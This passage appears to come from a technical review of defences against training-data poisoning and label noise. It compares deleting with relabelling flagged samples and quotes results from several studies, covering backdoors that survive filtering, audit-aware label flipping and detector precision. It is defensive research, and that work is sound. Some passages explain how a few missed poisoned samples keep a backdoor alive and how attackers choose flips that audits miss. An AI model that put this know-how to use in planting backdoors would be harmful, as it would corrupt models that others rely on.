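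It is difficult to measure fairly how often a detector's false alarms fall on hard samples. *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding* (2026) counts a correctly labelled sample as hard if it ranks among the most difficult 10%, 20% or 30% of its class, and checks whether hard samples are over-represented among those wrongly removed. But the difficulty score resembles the detector's own score, and this similarity produces some over-representation by itself. The study therefore makes no causal claim.

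Some detectors make mistakes that reduce accuracy less. Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied an attack that plants a chain of similar unlabelled images so that a wrong label spreads from one to the next. His detector looks for images whose predictions change in step with those of a few others during training. The clean images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of other images, so removing one would leave its near-copies in the training set. When the attack failed, the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean images, and removing them caused no significant loss of accuracy.

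The size of the flagged group also matters. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) applied three detectors to 870,514 apps. It measured models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen app that was removed from Google Play above a randomly chosen one that was not. Deleting the 7,598 apps that all three detectors flagged lowered the AUC by 0.0003, from about 0.79. Deleting every app that one of the detectors flagged lowered it by 0.0232. No deletion setting improved the model. However, the test labels also contained errors, so part of the loss may come from scoring a cleaner model against wrong labels.

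### Removing wrong labels from a fitted model

Removing flagged samples can still help when the detector is imperfect, because the harm from wrong labels often outweighs the benefit of extra data (*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, 2025). The clearest recent evidence comes from *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), by Li, Fan and colleagues, who are a different group from the one behind TraceGuard.

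Their detector works on a model that has already learned its wrong labels, when a sample's loss no longer gives it away. It uses the gradient g, the list of changes to the model's internal numbers that would reduce the loss on one sample. As the model learns a label, the whole gradient shrinks by the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to that label. The detector takes the size of each entry and divides by the total:

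allocation = |g| / (sum of all entries of |g|)

The shrinking factor cancels, which leaves a pattern of where training on the sample would change the network. A cat labelled "dog" produces a pattern unlike that of most dogs. The detector averages the patterns in each class, finds the other class that the sample most resembles, and recomputes the sample's pattern with that class as the label. It flags the sample if the new label fits better than the old one, so the defender doesn't have to choose a threshold.

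Li, Fan and colleagues tested removal on eleven sets of noisy labels with two networks each, and ran each of the 22 settings five times. They deleted the flagged images and retrained with the same recipe and random seed. As a control, they deleted the same number of random images. The table shows some of the results for a small vision transformer, one of the two networks.

| Labels | Data removed | Share of removed labels that were wrong | Accuracy before | Flagged images removed | Random images removed |
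|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, human labels, 9% wrong | 5.2% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 96.3% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10, human labels, 40% wrong | 29.8% | 97.5% | 72.1% | 89.1% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR-10, random errors, 58% wrong | 56.4% | 99.5% | 48.1% | 94.7% | 49.9% |
| Food photographs, web labels, 18% wrong | 14.2% | 72.6% | 80.3% | 82.2% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-10, clean labels | 0.2% | none | 98.4% | 98.3% | 98.4% |
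| CIFAR-100, clean labels | 1.2% | none | 90.8% | 90.7% | 90.9% |

Removing the flagged images raised accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 points on average. Removing random images changed it by between −1.7 and +1.8 points, even when more than half the data was removed. Random removal leaves the share of wrong labels unchanged, so this control isolates the effect of having fewer samples. When the labels were clean, the detector removed at most 1.2% of the data, and accuracy changed by at most 0.13 points.

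Removing the flagged samples barely reduced accuracy on clean data here, for several reasons. The detector flagged few correctly labelled images. In the setting with 40% wrong human labels, it deleted only about 370 of them, or 1.2%. The networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they needed fewer examples of each class. The detector also left many ambiguous images in the training set and missed most of the label errors between similar classes, such as two kinds of tree.

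Extra false alarms did little harm either. Confident Learning removed up to 2.8 times as many images as Li, Fan and colleagues' detector, and a smaller share of them had wrong labels (84.6% on average, against 93.7%). Accuracy after retraining was nearly the same for both methods (90.3% and 90.2%). When Li, Fan and colleagues removed the same number of images as their detector had, but chose those with the highest loss, accuracy was only 85.8%.

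These experiments did not test a poisoning attack, and an attacker could change the result. The measurements on clean labels are the most likely to carry over, since they show how much accuracy is lost by running the detector when there is nothing to find. The large accuracy gains probably would not carry over, because a backdoor barely lowers ordinary accuracy. Detection could also get harder, because backdoored images share a trigger and a label, while accidental errors are scattered. The backdoored images may therefore produce similar gradients and shift the average pattern of their class towards their own.

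The larger difference between mislabelled and poisoned data is the effect of the bad samples that the detector misses. In the setting with 40% wrong labels, about 16% of the labels left after filtering were still wrong, yet accuracy rose by 17 points because the correct labels outweighed the scattered errors. Correct labels can't offset a trigger in the same way, because the trigger appears only in poisoned images.

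### Removing correctly labelled poison

Han and colleagues tested removal against deliberate attacks. By default, their detector, SAGE, uses 20 verified clean images, two from each CIFAR-10 class, and two confirmed poisoned images. A network trained on a different dataset turns each image into features. To judge a training image, SAGE averages the clean or poisoned labels of these 22 examples, giving more weight to those with more similar features, and removes the image if the poisoned examples carry at least half the total weight.

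One of the attacks, gradient matching, alters correctly labelled images so that training on them pushes the model towards misclassifying one chosen test picture. For this attack, the success rate is the share of 20 trials in which the model misclassifies that picture. Han and colleagues compared SAGE with the filter of Peri and colleagues, with EPIC, which drops images whose gradients are isolated from the rest, and with Meta-Sift. Zeng, Pan and colleagues introduced Meta-Sift in *META-SIFT* (2022) to pick out a small clean subset. Han and colleagues used it as a filter by deleting the 1,000 images it ranked lowest. The table shows results for 500 poisoned images altered at medium strength.

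| Defence | Images removed | Poisoned images among them | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Peri and colleagues' filter | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

SAGE and EPIC stopped the attack equally often, but EPIC deleted 40% of the dataset. Deleting that share at random would have removed about 200 of the 500 poisoned images, more than EPIC caught. Peri and colleagues' filter found 799 of 800 poisoned frogs in their own test but only 39 of the 500 poisoned images here, so a filter's recall against one attack is a poor guide to its recall against another.

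The last two columns should be read with caution. Deleting 225 images out of 50,000 is unlikely to lower accuracy by nearly five points, and leaving 461 poisoned images in place should not cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 10%. All four defended models lost a similar amount of accuracy, so they may have differed from the undefended ones in some way besides the deletions. The counts of removed images are better evidence than the changes in accuracy.

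Han and colleagues describe a single fixed training recipe for their backdoor tests, which makes their accuracy figures easier to interpret. Each attack poisoned 500 images, 1% of the data. SAGE lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 points in one attack and by at most half a point in the other three, but it left attack success rates of 13% to 46%. FLARE, which checks all of a network's layers for unusual activity, cut attack success to about 10% or less, but models trained on the remaining samples had clean accuracies of only 46% to 55%.

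The number of clean images SAGE removed depended heavily on the choice of verified examples. In a test on three attacks, it removed about 200 clean images when the clean examples covered every class. When Han and colleagues picked the clean examples at random, it removed between 1,500 and 2,200, even where it caught less of the poison. A random pick can leave a class with no verified example. If that class is trucks, a clean truck image has no verified truck to resemble, so the two confirmed poisons count for more in its score. SAGE can then remove the image even though it is unusual only in relation to the reference set. Covering every class therefore mattered more than the total number of verified examples.

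### Clean data lost in speech and malware filters

Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense Against Poisoning Attacks*, filtered 85,511 one-second recordings of spoken words. The attacker had added a quiet clap to about 5,400 recordings of miscellaneous words and relabelled them "left". The defence learns features without the labels and sorts the recordings into 1,000 clusters. In each cluster, it keeps the recordings with the most common label and deletes the rest. It then uses the remaining recordings to refine the features and repeats the sorting.

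The full defence removed 99.7% of the poisoned recordings and 5.5% of the clean ones, and attack success fell from 99.75% to 0.25%. Accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 94.9% for a perfect filter that deleted only the poison. One twelfth of the test recordings carried the clap, so this is not purely clean accuracy. A simpler version without the second round reached 93.6% even though it removed more of the clean recordings (7.4%), so the number of clean recordings lost does not explain the difference. With no attack, the full defence deleted 5.45% of the recordings and lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 93.8%.

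Deleting only from the class with the most flags reduced the loss of clean data to 0.26%. But when the attacker poisoned a smaller class, this method picked the wrong class, and the attack still succeeded 97.5% of the time. The full defence also failed when the clap was louder, removing only 0.02% of the poison while deleting 5.8% of the clean recordings. This was probably because the louder clap gathered the poisoned recordings into their own clusters, where "left" was the most common label.

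Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, studied a stream of new files that a security company uses to retrain its malware detector. The attacker modifies malicious programs so that the company labels them harmless and trains on them. As a defence, three models examine different aspects of each file, and the file enters the training set only if all three agree. Otherwise it is left out and can be sent for manual analysis. This is much stricter than Brodley and Friedl's consensus filter, which removes a sample only if the vote to remove it is unanimous.

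The filter stopped 95.6% of the heavily modified files but also held back 15.5% of the clean ones. One model, which examines the structure of the file, caught 94.2% of the modified files on its own. The other two models added only 1.4 points of recall, and each added another check that clean files could fail. Dolejš and colleagues don't report the accuracy of a malware detector retrained on the filtered stream, so the effect of losing that 15.5% is unknown.

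The filter's main reported figure also applies to one of the less harmful attacks. With heavy modification, the retrained detector caught 93.1% of malware, down from 94.7%. With the lightest modification, which added two entries to the list of outside functions that a program uses, it caught 86.0%.

### Why a few missed poisons matter

A backdoor can survive a filter that removes nearly all the poisoned samples. The trigger is a simple pattern that always comes with the same label, and no clean sample contains it, so the remaining data contains no counterexamples. Whether the backdoor survives depends more on the number of poisoned samples left than on their share of the data.

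If k poisoned samples are enough to plant the backdoor, and the attacker has poisoned a share π of N samples, the detector's recall r must satisfy

r > 1 − k / (πN)

With k at 50, a defender needs a recall above 95% against 1,000 poisoned images and above 99% against 5,000. An attacker who can add more poisoned images can therefore defeat a filter that was previously adequate.

Thebaud and colleagues tested this by keeping all the clean recordings and deleting all but a chosen number of the poisoned ones. Leaving in a few dozen of the about 5,400 poisoned recordings was enough to make attack success rise sharply. Accuracy stayed near 94.7% throughout, so it did not indicate that the backdoor had returned.

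This pushes a defender to lower the threshold and so lose more clean data. In the speech defence, the number of clusters acts as the threshold. With fewer clusters, more recordings differ from the majority around them, so the filter removes more of both the poison and the clean data. Catching the last few poisoned samples often means removing the most clean data, because those samples look most like clean data.

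Some attacks weaken when only about half of their poison is removed. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small pictures in 200 classes, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, yet the success rate of an attack that targets single test pictures fell from 30% to 10%. Han and colleagues suggest that this attack works only if a large part of its poison remains. A defender who doesn't know which attack was used can't assume that partial removal will be enough.

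Poisoned samples that the filter misses can also disable later defences if the defender treats the filtered data as trusted. Han and colleagues cite a test of five defences by Zeng and colleagues on this point. One of the defences, I-BAU, uses 1,000 trusted images to remove backdoors from trained models. Poisoning eight of those images raised the attack success rate after the repair from 13% to 82%.

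## Giving flagged samples a new label

Relabelling can repair more than deletion, as with the patched horse, but it does more harm when the sample was already labelled correctly. The choice therefore depends on how often the flagged samples are bad and how often the defender can find the right label.

### Where a new label comes from

A new label can come from similar samples, a model's prediction or a person. If most of a picture's neighbours in feature space are horses, the picture is probably a horse. This method needs good features, and a network that has learned the wrong labels has poor ones. Li, Fan and colleagues studied image networks that had learned nearly all their wrong labels, and checked which other class lay nearest to each mislabelled image. It was the true class at most 8% of the time, which on CIFAR-10 was worse than guessing. Learning a wrong label had moved the image's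 features away from its true class. Their own method, which compares where training on each sample would change the network, identified the true class for between 39% and 93% of the wrong labels, with a median of 73%.

A model's prediction has the same weakness if the model learned from the suspect labels. The defender can avoid this by training only on unflagged samples, or by using a model that never saw the dataset. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) used the language models GPT-4 and PaLM 2 to judge whether one text was factually consistent with another, in four datasets that people had already labelled. The answers were averaged over four prompts per model. Two experts then judged the test examples where the models' answer differed from the original label, without seeing the answer or the label. When the models' confidence was over 95%, the experts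 agreed with the models' answer more than two-thirds of the time.

People can also give wrong labels. Nahum and colleagues paid crowd workers to label 400 of the same examples, three workers to each, and rejected about half the submissions as careless. Even so, the workers' agreement was only 0.07, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two experts' agreement was 0.49 on a harder subset, and 0.85 after they discussed their differences. GPT-4's agreement across its four prompts was 0.71, but that measures only consistency, and the model can make the same mistake four times. Careful human labelling probably gives the best replacement labels available, but it is too slow for thousands of false alarms.

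### A vote among neighbours

Paudice and colleagues designed a simple relabelling rule to defend against label flipping. Its two settings are the number of neighbours k and a confidence threshold η between 0.5 and 1.

1. Take a training sample and find the k other samples closest to it, by straight-line distance between their input values.
2. Find the most common label among those k samples and the share of them that have it. This share is the confidence.
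3. If the confidence is at least η, give the sample that label.
4. Otherwise, leave the sample's label as it is.

The defender does this for every sample and can repeat the procedure until no label changes. Suppose k is 10 and seven of the messages nearest to an email labelled legitimate are labelled spam. The confidence is 0.7, so the rule relabels the email as spam if η is 0.6 and keeps the original label if η is 0.8. The rule needs no separate detector, because a sample whose label already matches the vote keeps it.

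With two classes, the threshold has no effect when η is 0.5, because the most common label always has at least half the votes. Every sample then takes its neighbours' majority label. Paudice and colleagues used this setting in their main experiment. They expected it to work because an attacker trying to do the most damage flips the labels of samples far from the boundary between the classes, where nearly all the neighbours belong to the true class.

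They tested the rule on the breast-cancer, spam and digit data from their attack experiments, with the digits limited to ones and sevens. Each of ten random splits had 100 training samples and 100 trusted samples for choosing k. Flipping 20 of the 100 training labels had raised an undefended model's error several-fold. With relabelling, the error on the breast-cancer and spam data was about the same as without an attack, and on the digits it was very slightly higher.

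When there was no attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse. Paudice and colleagues attribute this to correctly labelled samples whose labels the rule changed. Most of these should lie where the classes overlap, and the authors expect about equal shares in both classes, which would leave the boundary roughly where it was.

On the breast-cancer data, raising η weakened the defence because the rule changed fewer labels, while a low η reduced accuracy slightly more when there was no attack. A larger k worked better against heavy poisoning but slightly worse with little or none. In a simplified case where 20% of labels are flipped at random and all the neighbours truly belong to the sample's class, the majority of three neighbours is wrong about 10% of the time and the majority of eleven about 1%. But near a class boundary, a larger neighbourhood takes in more samples from the other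 class.

Paudice and colleagues used small datasets and a linear classifier, and did not compare relabelling with deletion. They leave two harder attacks for later work, one in which the attacker tries to avoid detection and one in which the flipped samples support each other. If an attacker flips a whole cluster of similar samples, a vote among neighbours will return the attacker's label.

Letting the neighbours decide every label would also produce many wrong labels on a larger dataset. Dey and Islam report that a neighbour vote classifies 96.3% of CIFAR-10 correctly when the features come from DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels. If that rate holds for the 50,000 training images, relabelling all of them by vote would leave about 1,850 with wrong labels, more than the 1,500 that the FLIP attack changes. The rule therefore needs a higher η here, even though it would then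 correct fewer of the flipped labels.

### Why a right label does more than removal

Kong, Shen and Huang (2022) argue in *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling* that relabelling harmful samples lowers test loss more than deleting them. They use influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how the trained model would change if one sample counted slightly more or less. Koh and Liang (2017) brought this method from statistics to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

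Let N be the number of training samples and ℓ(z) the loss on sample z. Training minimises the average loss. Now add a small extra term, ε × ℓ(z), and ask how the test loss changes as ε grows from zero. The rate of change is the influence of z:

Φ(z) = −∇L · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the sample's loss, and ∇L is the gradient of the test loss. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. If Φ(z) is positive, giving the sample more weight raises the test loss, so the sample is harmful.

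Every sample starts with a weight of 1/N, so removing one means setting ε to −1/N:

change in test loss from removal ≈ −Φ(z) / N

Koh and Liang checked this estimate on handwritten digits by retraining a simple classifier without each of the 500 most influential training samples in turn. The predicted and actual changes matched closely.

Relabelling takes the weight of 1/N away from the sample with its old label and gives it to the same sample with its new label. With two classes, let p be the model's probability for the given label. The loss is −log p before relabelling and −log(1 − p) afterwards. The gradient therefore changes by

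∇p / (1 − p) + ∇p / p = ∇p / (p(1 − p)) = −∇ℓ(z) / (1 − p)

The last step uses ∇ℓ(z) = −∇p / p. Nothing else in the influence formula changes, so

change in test loss from relabelling ≈ −Φ(z) / (N(1 − p))

Relabelling a sample has 1/(1 − p) times the effect of removing it, where p is the probability the model gives to the sample's original label. During training, the sample pulls the model's score towards that label with a strength of 1 − p. Removal ends that pull, while relabelling ends it and adds a pull of strength p in the other direction, which makes a total shift of 1. Relabelling therefore has 1.25 times the effect of removal at p = 0.2 and ten times the effect at p = 0.9.

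The factor is always greater than one, so relabelling a harmful sample lowers the test loss more than removing it does, at least for small changes. The extra gain is p/(1 − p) times the gain from removal, and is largest for wrong labels that the model has mostly learned.

### What the argument assumes

The result holds only if the defender has correctly identified the harmful samples. Kong and colleagues cannot compute Φ from the test data, so they use a validation set, which must be clean and resemble the test data. For their simple classifiers, they set aside 30% of the training samples as the validation set. Relabelling helps less when this set is smaller. On digits with 40% of the labels wrong, the test loss was 0.52 with no defence, 0.34 after relabelling with 100 validation samples, and 0.08 with 1,000.

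As when tuning a threshold, a clean validation set reveals little about a backdoor, because backdoored samples may barely affect the loss on clean data or may even appear to reduce it.

The argument also adds up the effects of single samples as if they were independent. If 1,000 patched pictures are labelled "car", removing one changes almost nothing because the model still learns the same rule from the other 999. Removing all of them removes the backdoor, a much larger effect than the sum of the single effects. The formula also assumes that training has found the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which is true of some simple classifiers but not of deep networks. Kong and colleagues found the estimates less reliable for them.

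Their experiments mostly support relabelling. They used ten datasets without adding any wrong labels, so the harmful samples were those that raised the validation loss. With a simple two-class model, relabelling these samples gave a test loss 1% to 11% lower than deleting them on nine of the datasets, and the same loss on the tenth. They chose the cut-off for Φ on clean validation data, since relabelling too many samples can do harm.

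The results on CIFAR-10 with all ten classes depended on the network:

| Test loss on CIFAR-10 | No change | Harmful samples deleted | Harmful samples relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Small network | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.26 |

Kong and colleagues suggest that the small network classified images too poorly to reveal which samples were harmful. The relabelling then resembled random noise.

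A model can lower its test loss without becoming more accurate, just by being less confident when it is wrong. Kong and colleagues did measure accuracy for a faster variant, which treats the samples with the highest training loss as bad and pushes the model away from their labels. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels changed at random, it reached 82.9% accuracy, compared with 78.9% for a method that trained only on the low-loss samples. With 40% changed, the figures were 77.3% and 70.9%.

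### How precise the flags must be

The factor 1/(1 − p) also applies to clean samples flagged by mistake. Removing a helpful clean sample raises the test loss, and giving it the opposite label raises the loss 1/(1 − p) times as much. The model usually gives a correct label a higher probability than a wrong one, because other samples support it, so the factor is usually larger for clean samples than for mislabelled ones.

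An invented example shows how to calculate how precise a detector must be for relabelling to be worthwhile, which Kong and colleagues do not do. Suppose there are two classes, and removing a bad sample lowers the test loss by one unit while removing a clean one raises it by the same amount. The model gives the wrong labels a probability of 0.2 and the correct ones 0.6.

| Change in test loss | Remove | Relabel |
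|---|---|---|
| Bad sample | −1 | −1.25 |
| Clean sample | +1 | +2.5 |

If P is the precision, the average change in loss per flagged sample is 1 − 2P for removal and 2.5 − 3.75P for relabelling. Removal is better than keeping the samples when P is above 50%. Relabelling is better than keeping them when P is above 67%, and better than removing them when P is above about 86%. At 70% precision, removal lowers the loss by 0.4 units per flag and relabelling lowers it by 0.125.

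The break-even point moves if bad samples matter more than clean ones. Let b be the benefit of removing a bad sample and c the cost of removing a clean one. Relabelling beats removal when

P / (1 − P) > (c / b) × (odds for clean samples / odds for bad samples)

where the odds are p/(1 − p). In the example they are 1.5 and 0.25, so the right-hand side is 6. If a bad sample mattered five times as much as a clean one, it would be 1.2, and relabelling would beat removal from a precision of about 55%.

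Nahum and colleagues compared deleting flagged training examples with flipping their labels. They flagged examples when the language models strongly favoured the other label, then trained a much smaller language model on the resulting data. Flipping worked better than deleting when the models were highly confident. For randomly chosen examples, deleting worked better because most of the flips replaced correct labels.

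Nahum and colleagues' flags were probably less than 86% precise. Even among test examples flagged with over 95% confidence, experts confirmed only a little over two-thirds as errors. Flipping could still work better than deletion if the wrong labels mattered more than the correct ones, or if many of the false alarms were borderline cases. Nahum and colleagues suggest that the difference came from the amount of data. They had at most 3,360 examples for training and validation, and between 6% and 21% of the labels they checked were wrong, so deletion removed a noticeable part of a small dataset.

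### Finding the right class

A defender who knows that a label is wrong can infer the correct one if there are only two classes, but with ten classes, nine possible labels remain. If the defender relabels a horse from "car" to "deer", the label is still wrong, and deleting the sample would have been better.

Kong and colleagues avoid this problem by not choosing a new class. For more than two classes, their new target changes the sample's loss from −log p to −log(1 − p), as in the two-class case. This pushes the model away from the given label without specifying which other class is right. Their proof therefore works for any number of classes, but the method doesn't produce a corrected dataset.

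A method that does choose a class makes the data cleaner only if more of the labels it changes are right afterwards than before. If 60% of those labels were wrong and 40% were right, more than 40% of the new ones must be right for the number of errors to fall. Beating deletion is harder, because deletion leaves no errors among those samples, so the correct new labels have to help more than the wrong ones hurt.

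Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels*, measured how often the new labels were right. Their method, Relabeler, first accepts samples whose labels match the majority label among their neighbours. It then trains a model on the accepted samples and accepts any others whose labels match the model's predictions. It repeats this step until it finds no more samples to accept, then flags the rest.

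For each candidate class, Relabeler multiplies the probability that the content belongs to that class by the probability that a sample of that class would receive the flagged sample's current label. It then chooses the class with the highest product. Suppose a flagged picture is labelled "deer", and the model trained on accepted samples gives 55% to dog, 43% to horse and 2% to deer. If horses are mislabelled as deer 10% of the time and dogs 1% of the time, horse scores 0.043 and dog 0.0055. If actual deer are labelled correctly 90% of the time, deer scores 0.018. Relabeler therefore chooses "horse", although the model gave dog a slightly higher probability.

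There is no record of which labels were changed to which, so Relabeler estimates the pattern. It trains a second model to reproduce the labels of the flagged samples, applies that model to the accepted samples, and learns the pattern from the resulting pairs of correct and reproduced labels. This helped on every dataset. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with 20% of the labels wrong, the share of correct changes rose from 25% with the content model alone to 38% with both models.

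The table compares Relabeler with the version of Docta, an earlier method based on neighbours, that picks the highest-ranked label. The wrong labels were concentrated on samples that were hard to classify.

| Dataset | Classes | Wrong before | Relabeler: changes that were right | Relabeler: wrong after | Docta: changes that were right | Docta: wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait headlines | 2 | 20% | 96% | 1.7% | 85% | 3.7% |
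| | | 40% | 98% | 5.9% | 69% | 21.7% |
| AG News | 4 | 20% | 77% | 6.8% | 73% | 11.3% |
| | | 40% | 89% | 14.0% | 61% | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 20% | 85% | 4.0% | 79% | 8.4% |
| | | 40% | 91% | 7.5% | 68% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 20% | 38% | 20.3% | 48% | 32.5% |
| | | 40% | 46% | 34.5% | 41% | 47.9% |
| CodeXGLUE (program code) | 2 | 20% | 33% | 19.9% | 24% | 38.9% |
| | | 40% | 53% | 36.4% | 41% | 44.7% |

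Relabeler removed most of the errors from the easier datasets. On CIFAR-100 and CodeXGLUE with 20% wrong labels, it left the number of errors about the same, and Docta added many more. (The CodeXGLUE figures for Relabeler at that level are not quite consistent, because with two classes, changes that are right only a third of the time should increase the number of errors.) CodeXGLUE also shows that relabelling can be hard even with two classes if the method can't tell them apart.

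Relabeler's changes were more often right at 40% noise than at 20% on every dataset, probably because a larger share of its flags fell on wrong labels. That share would probably be much smaller if an attacker poisoned only 1% of the data. Docta's accuracy mostly fell as noise rose, as one would expect when more of the neighbours have wrong labels.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a classifier on AG News, and its accuracy rose from 71.2% with the noisy labels to 73.4% with Docta and 75.5% with Relabeler. They did not test deleting the flagged samples, so the results do not show whether deletion would have worked better.

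### Backdoors planted through labels alone

Relabelling looks most promising against an attack such as FLIP, which changes only the labels. Dey and Islam tested how well a defender can find the flipped labels, keeping the usual neighbour score and varying only the features used to find the neighbours. In their dog-to-cat test, with features from the poisoned model, the score ranked a flipped label above an unflipped one 55% of the time, close to chance. With DINOv2 features, it did so 97% of the time. Features from a network of the same design trained on correct labels reached 99.5%, so the poisoned model's features failed because it had learned the flipped labels.

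Their best audit averages the DINOv2 features of each class, recomputes the average without the 20% of images furthest from it, and flags images that fit another class better than their own. The table shows its results for two versions of FLIP, each with 1,500 changed labels. The first two rows use a cutoff that catches 90% of the changed labels. A real defender couldn't locate that cutoff exactly. The other rows show results from retraining after applying a separate cutoff.

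| | Truck to deer | Dog to cat |
|---|---|---|
| Images deleted to catch 90% of the changed labels | 1,419 | 3,432 |
| Share of those with changed labels | 95% | 39% |
| Images deleted before retraining | 2,981 | 2,728 |
| Clean accuracy before and after | 89.5%, 92.2% | 89.3%, 91.9% |
| Attack success rate before and after | 99.7%, 0.2% | 94.7%, 24.3% |

By the 86% rule in the invented example, the truck-to-deer flags would be precise enough to relabel, but not the dog-to-cat flags. Yet removing the dog-to-cat flags raised clean accuracy by 2.5 points, even though fewer than half the deleted images had changed labels. If bad and clean samples mattered equally, removal should not have helped. A flipped label therefore did much more harm there than the loss of a clean image, so precision alone is not enough to decide how to treat flagged samples.

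A model trained on entirely correct labels reached 92.6% accuracy, so perfect relabelling could have added only about 0.3 points to the accuracy after deletion on truck-to-deer and 0.7 points on dog-to-cat. Relabelling has more room to reduce attack success on dog-to-cat, where deletion left it at 24%, compared with the 6% of triggered dogs that a clean model mistakes for cats. But correcting a FLIP sample does less than correcting a patched horse, because the FLIP image contains no trigger. Training on it can't teach the model to ignore the trigger, and it does little to offset the flipped labels that the audit misses.

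Automatic relabelling could make some of the same label changes as an attacker. Using correct labels and DINOv2 features, Dey and Islam counted 265 dog images in CIFAR-10 for which at least half the neighbours were cats. A neighbour vote could relabel most of these dogs as cats even without an attack. No truck image had deer as at least half its neighbours.

An attacker who knows the audit can choose label flips that it will miss, so relabelling won't correct them. When such an attacker flipped dog labels to cat, the class-average audit found only 1.4% of the flips, while the simpler neighbour count found 58.5% of them.

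Dey and Islam tested only deletion. In one comparison against an attacker who knew the audit, catching 45% of the flips instead of 28% made no clear difference to attack success. They therefore propose trying relabelling and reduced weights next.

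## Clean samples that are wrongly relabelled

Deleting a clean sample by mistake is over-filtering, and relabelling one by mistake is over-correction. Both remove a correct example from the training set, but over-correction also adds a mislabelled one.

A count of the wrong labels that remain after relabelling has three parts:

wrong labels left = bad samples missed + bad samples given another wrong label + clean samples given a wrong label

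The nearest-neighbour filter of Wang, Karami and colleagues missed 32 of 1,000 poisoned images and flagged about 5,415 clean ones. Suppose that all the poisoned images had wrong labels. Deleting the flagged images would leave only the 32 wrong labels that the filter missed. Relabelling them, with the right class chosen 90% of the time, would leave about 32 + 97 + 542 = 671 wrong labels, 542 of them on clean images that were labelled correctly before. At 80%, it would leave about 1,310, more than the 1,000 the attacker planted. The new errors on clean images have no trigger in common, so they would mostly lower clean accuracy and probably not restore the backdoor.

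### Which clean samples are at risk

Some inputs fit two classes. Suppose that 60% of a certain kind of blurry animal picture show cats and 40% show dogs. A relabeller that picks the likelier class will label all of them "cat", even if its probabilities are exactly right. The model already predicted "cat" for these pictures, so its accuracy may barely change. But after training on the new labels, it will give "cat" a probability near 100% instead of 60%, which greatly raises its loss on the pictures of dogs.

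Sometimes even people can't tell which label is correct. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, examined the 50 CIFAR-10 training images with the highest loss under their method. They found some wrong labels, but also images too ambiguous to judge, including one that could be a dog or a horse.

A vote among neighbours can also eliminate a small class. With two classes and 11 neighbours, a sample needs at least six neighbours from its own class to keep its label. If the class has only six members, each has at most five neighbours from that class, so a simple majority relabels all six, however clearly they differ from the rest. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* describes a method called Unicon that partly addresses the related problem in detection by selecting samples separately within each class, so that easy classes don't crowd out hard ones.

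### The best threshold depends on the noise

Kong and colleagues measured how much relabelling is too much. They trained a simple classifier on 11,684 images of handwritten ones and sevens, and scored each image by its influence on the loss over a clean validation set. They relabelled images that scored above a threshold. Their algorithm deletes images that score between zero and the threshold and keeps the rest. The table gives the test loss, with the number of relabelled images in brackets.

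| Threshold | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 50% flipped | 80% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relabelling | 0.0245 | 0.2567 | 0.6942 | 1.5975 |
| Strict (0.01) | 0.0235 (6) | 0.0443 (1,439) | 0.0903 (3,626) | 0.1009 (6,140) |
| Middle (0.002) | 0.0207 (71) | 0.0315 (1,721) | 0.0519 (4,139) | 0.0465 (6,545) |
| Loose (0.0002) | 0.0903 (530) | 0.0392 (1,804) | 0.0410 (4,193) | 0.0405 (6,589) |

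When no labels had been flipped, relabelling 71 images lowered the loss, but relabelling 530 nearly quadrupled it. The only difference between the middle and loose thresholds is that the middle one deletes 459 images that the loose one relabels. The loss was 0.0207 when these images were deleted and 0.0903 when they were relabelled. Almost all of them had correct labels, so the gap fairly directly measures how much more harm it can do to relabel clean images than to delete them.

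The 71 images probably had correct labels too, but changing those labels helped slightly. Kong and colleagues show that the most harmful images in clean data don't look like ordinary examples of their digit, and suggest that relabelling them may make the model more robust.

The derivation predicts that relabelling beats deletion for every harmful image, but it holds only for small changes. Flipping several hundred correct labels is not a small change if the model gives each one a probability of 99%, because each flip then raises the image's loss from 0.01 to 4.6.

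At 50% and 80% noise, the loose threshold did best. The reason is easiest to see with two classes and random errors. Let ε be the share of labels that are wrong, and let b be the probability that the sample belongs to the other class, judged from its content alone. The label is more likely wrong than right when

b × ε > (1 − b) × (1 − ε), which simplifies to b > 1 − ε

If 1% of labels are wrong, a defender should relabel a sample only when the other class has a probability above 99% given the sample's content. The threshold is 80% when 20% of labels are wrong, and 50% when half are. This rule needs accurate probabilities from a model that hasn't learned the suspect label. Paudice and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 in their main experiment, which suits data with half the labels wrong. This may help explain why relabelling made their classifier slightly worse when there was no attack.

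An attacker's errors follow a pattern, which can help the defender. In a group of images that share an odd patch and a label, ε may be close to 100%, even if it is only 1% in the whole dataset, so a much lower threshold is reasonable for that group.

### When the defender doesn't know the noise rate

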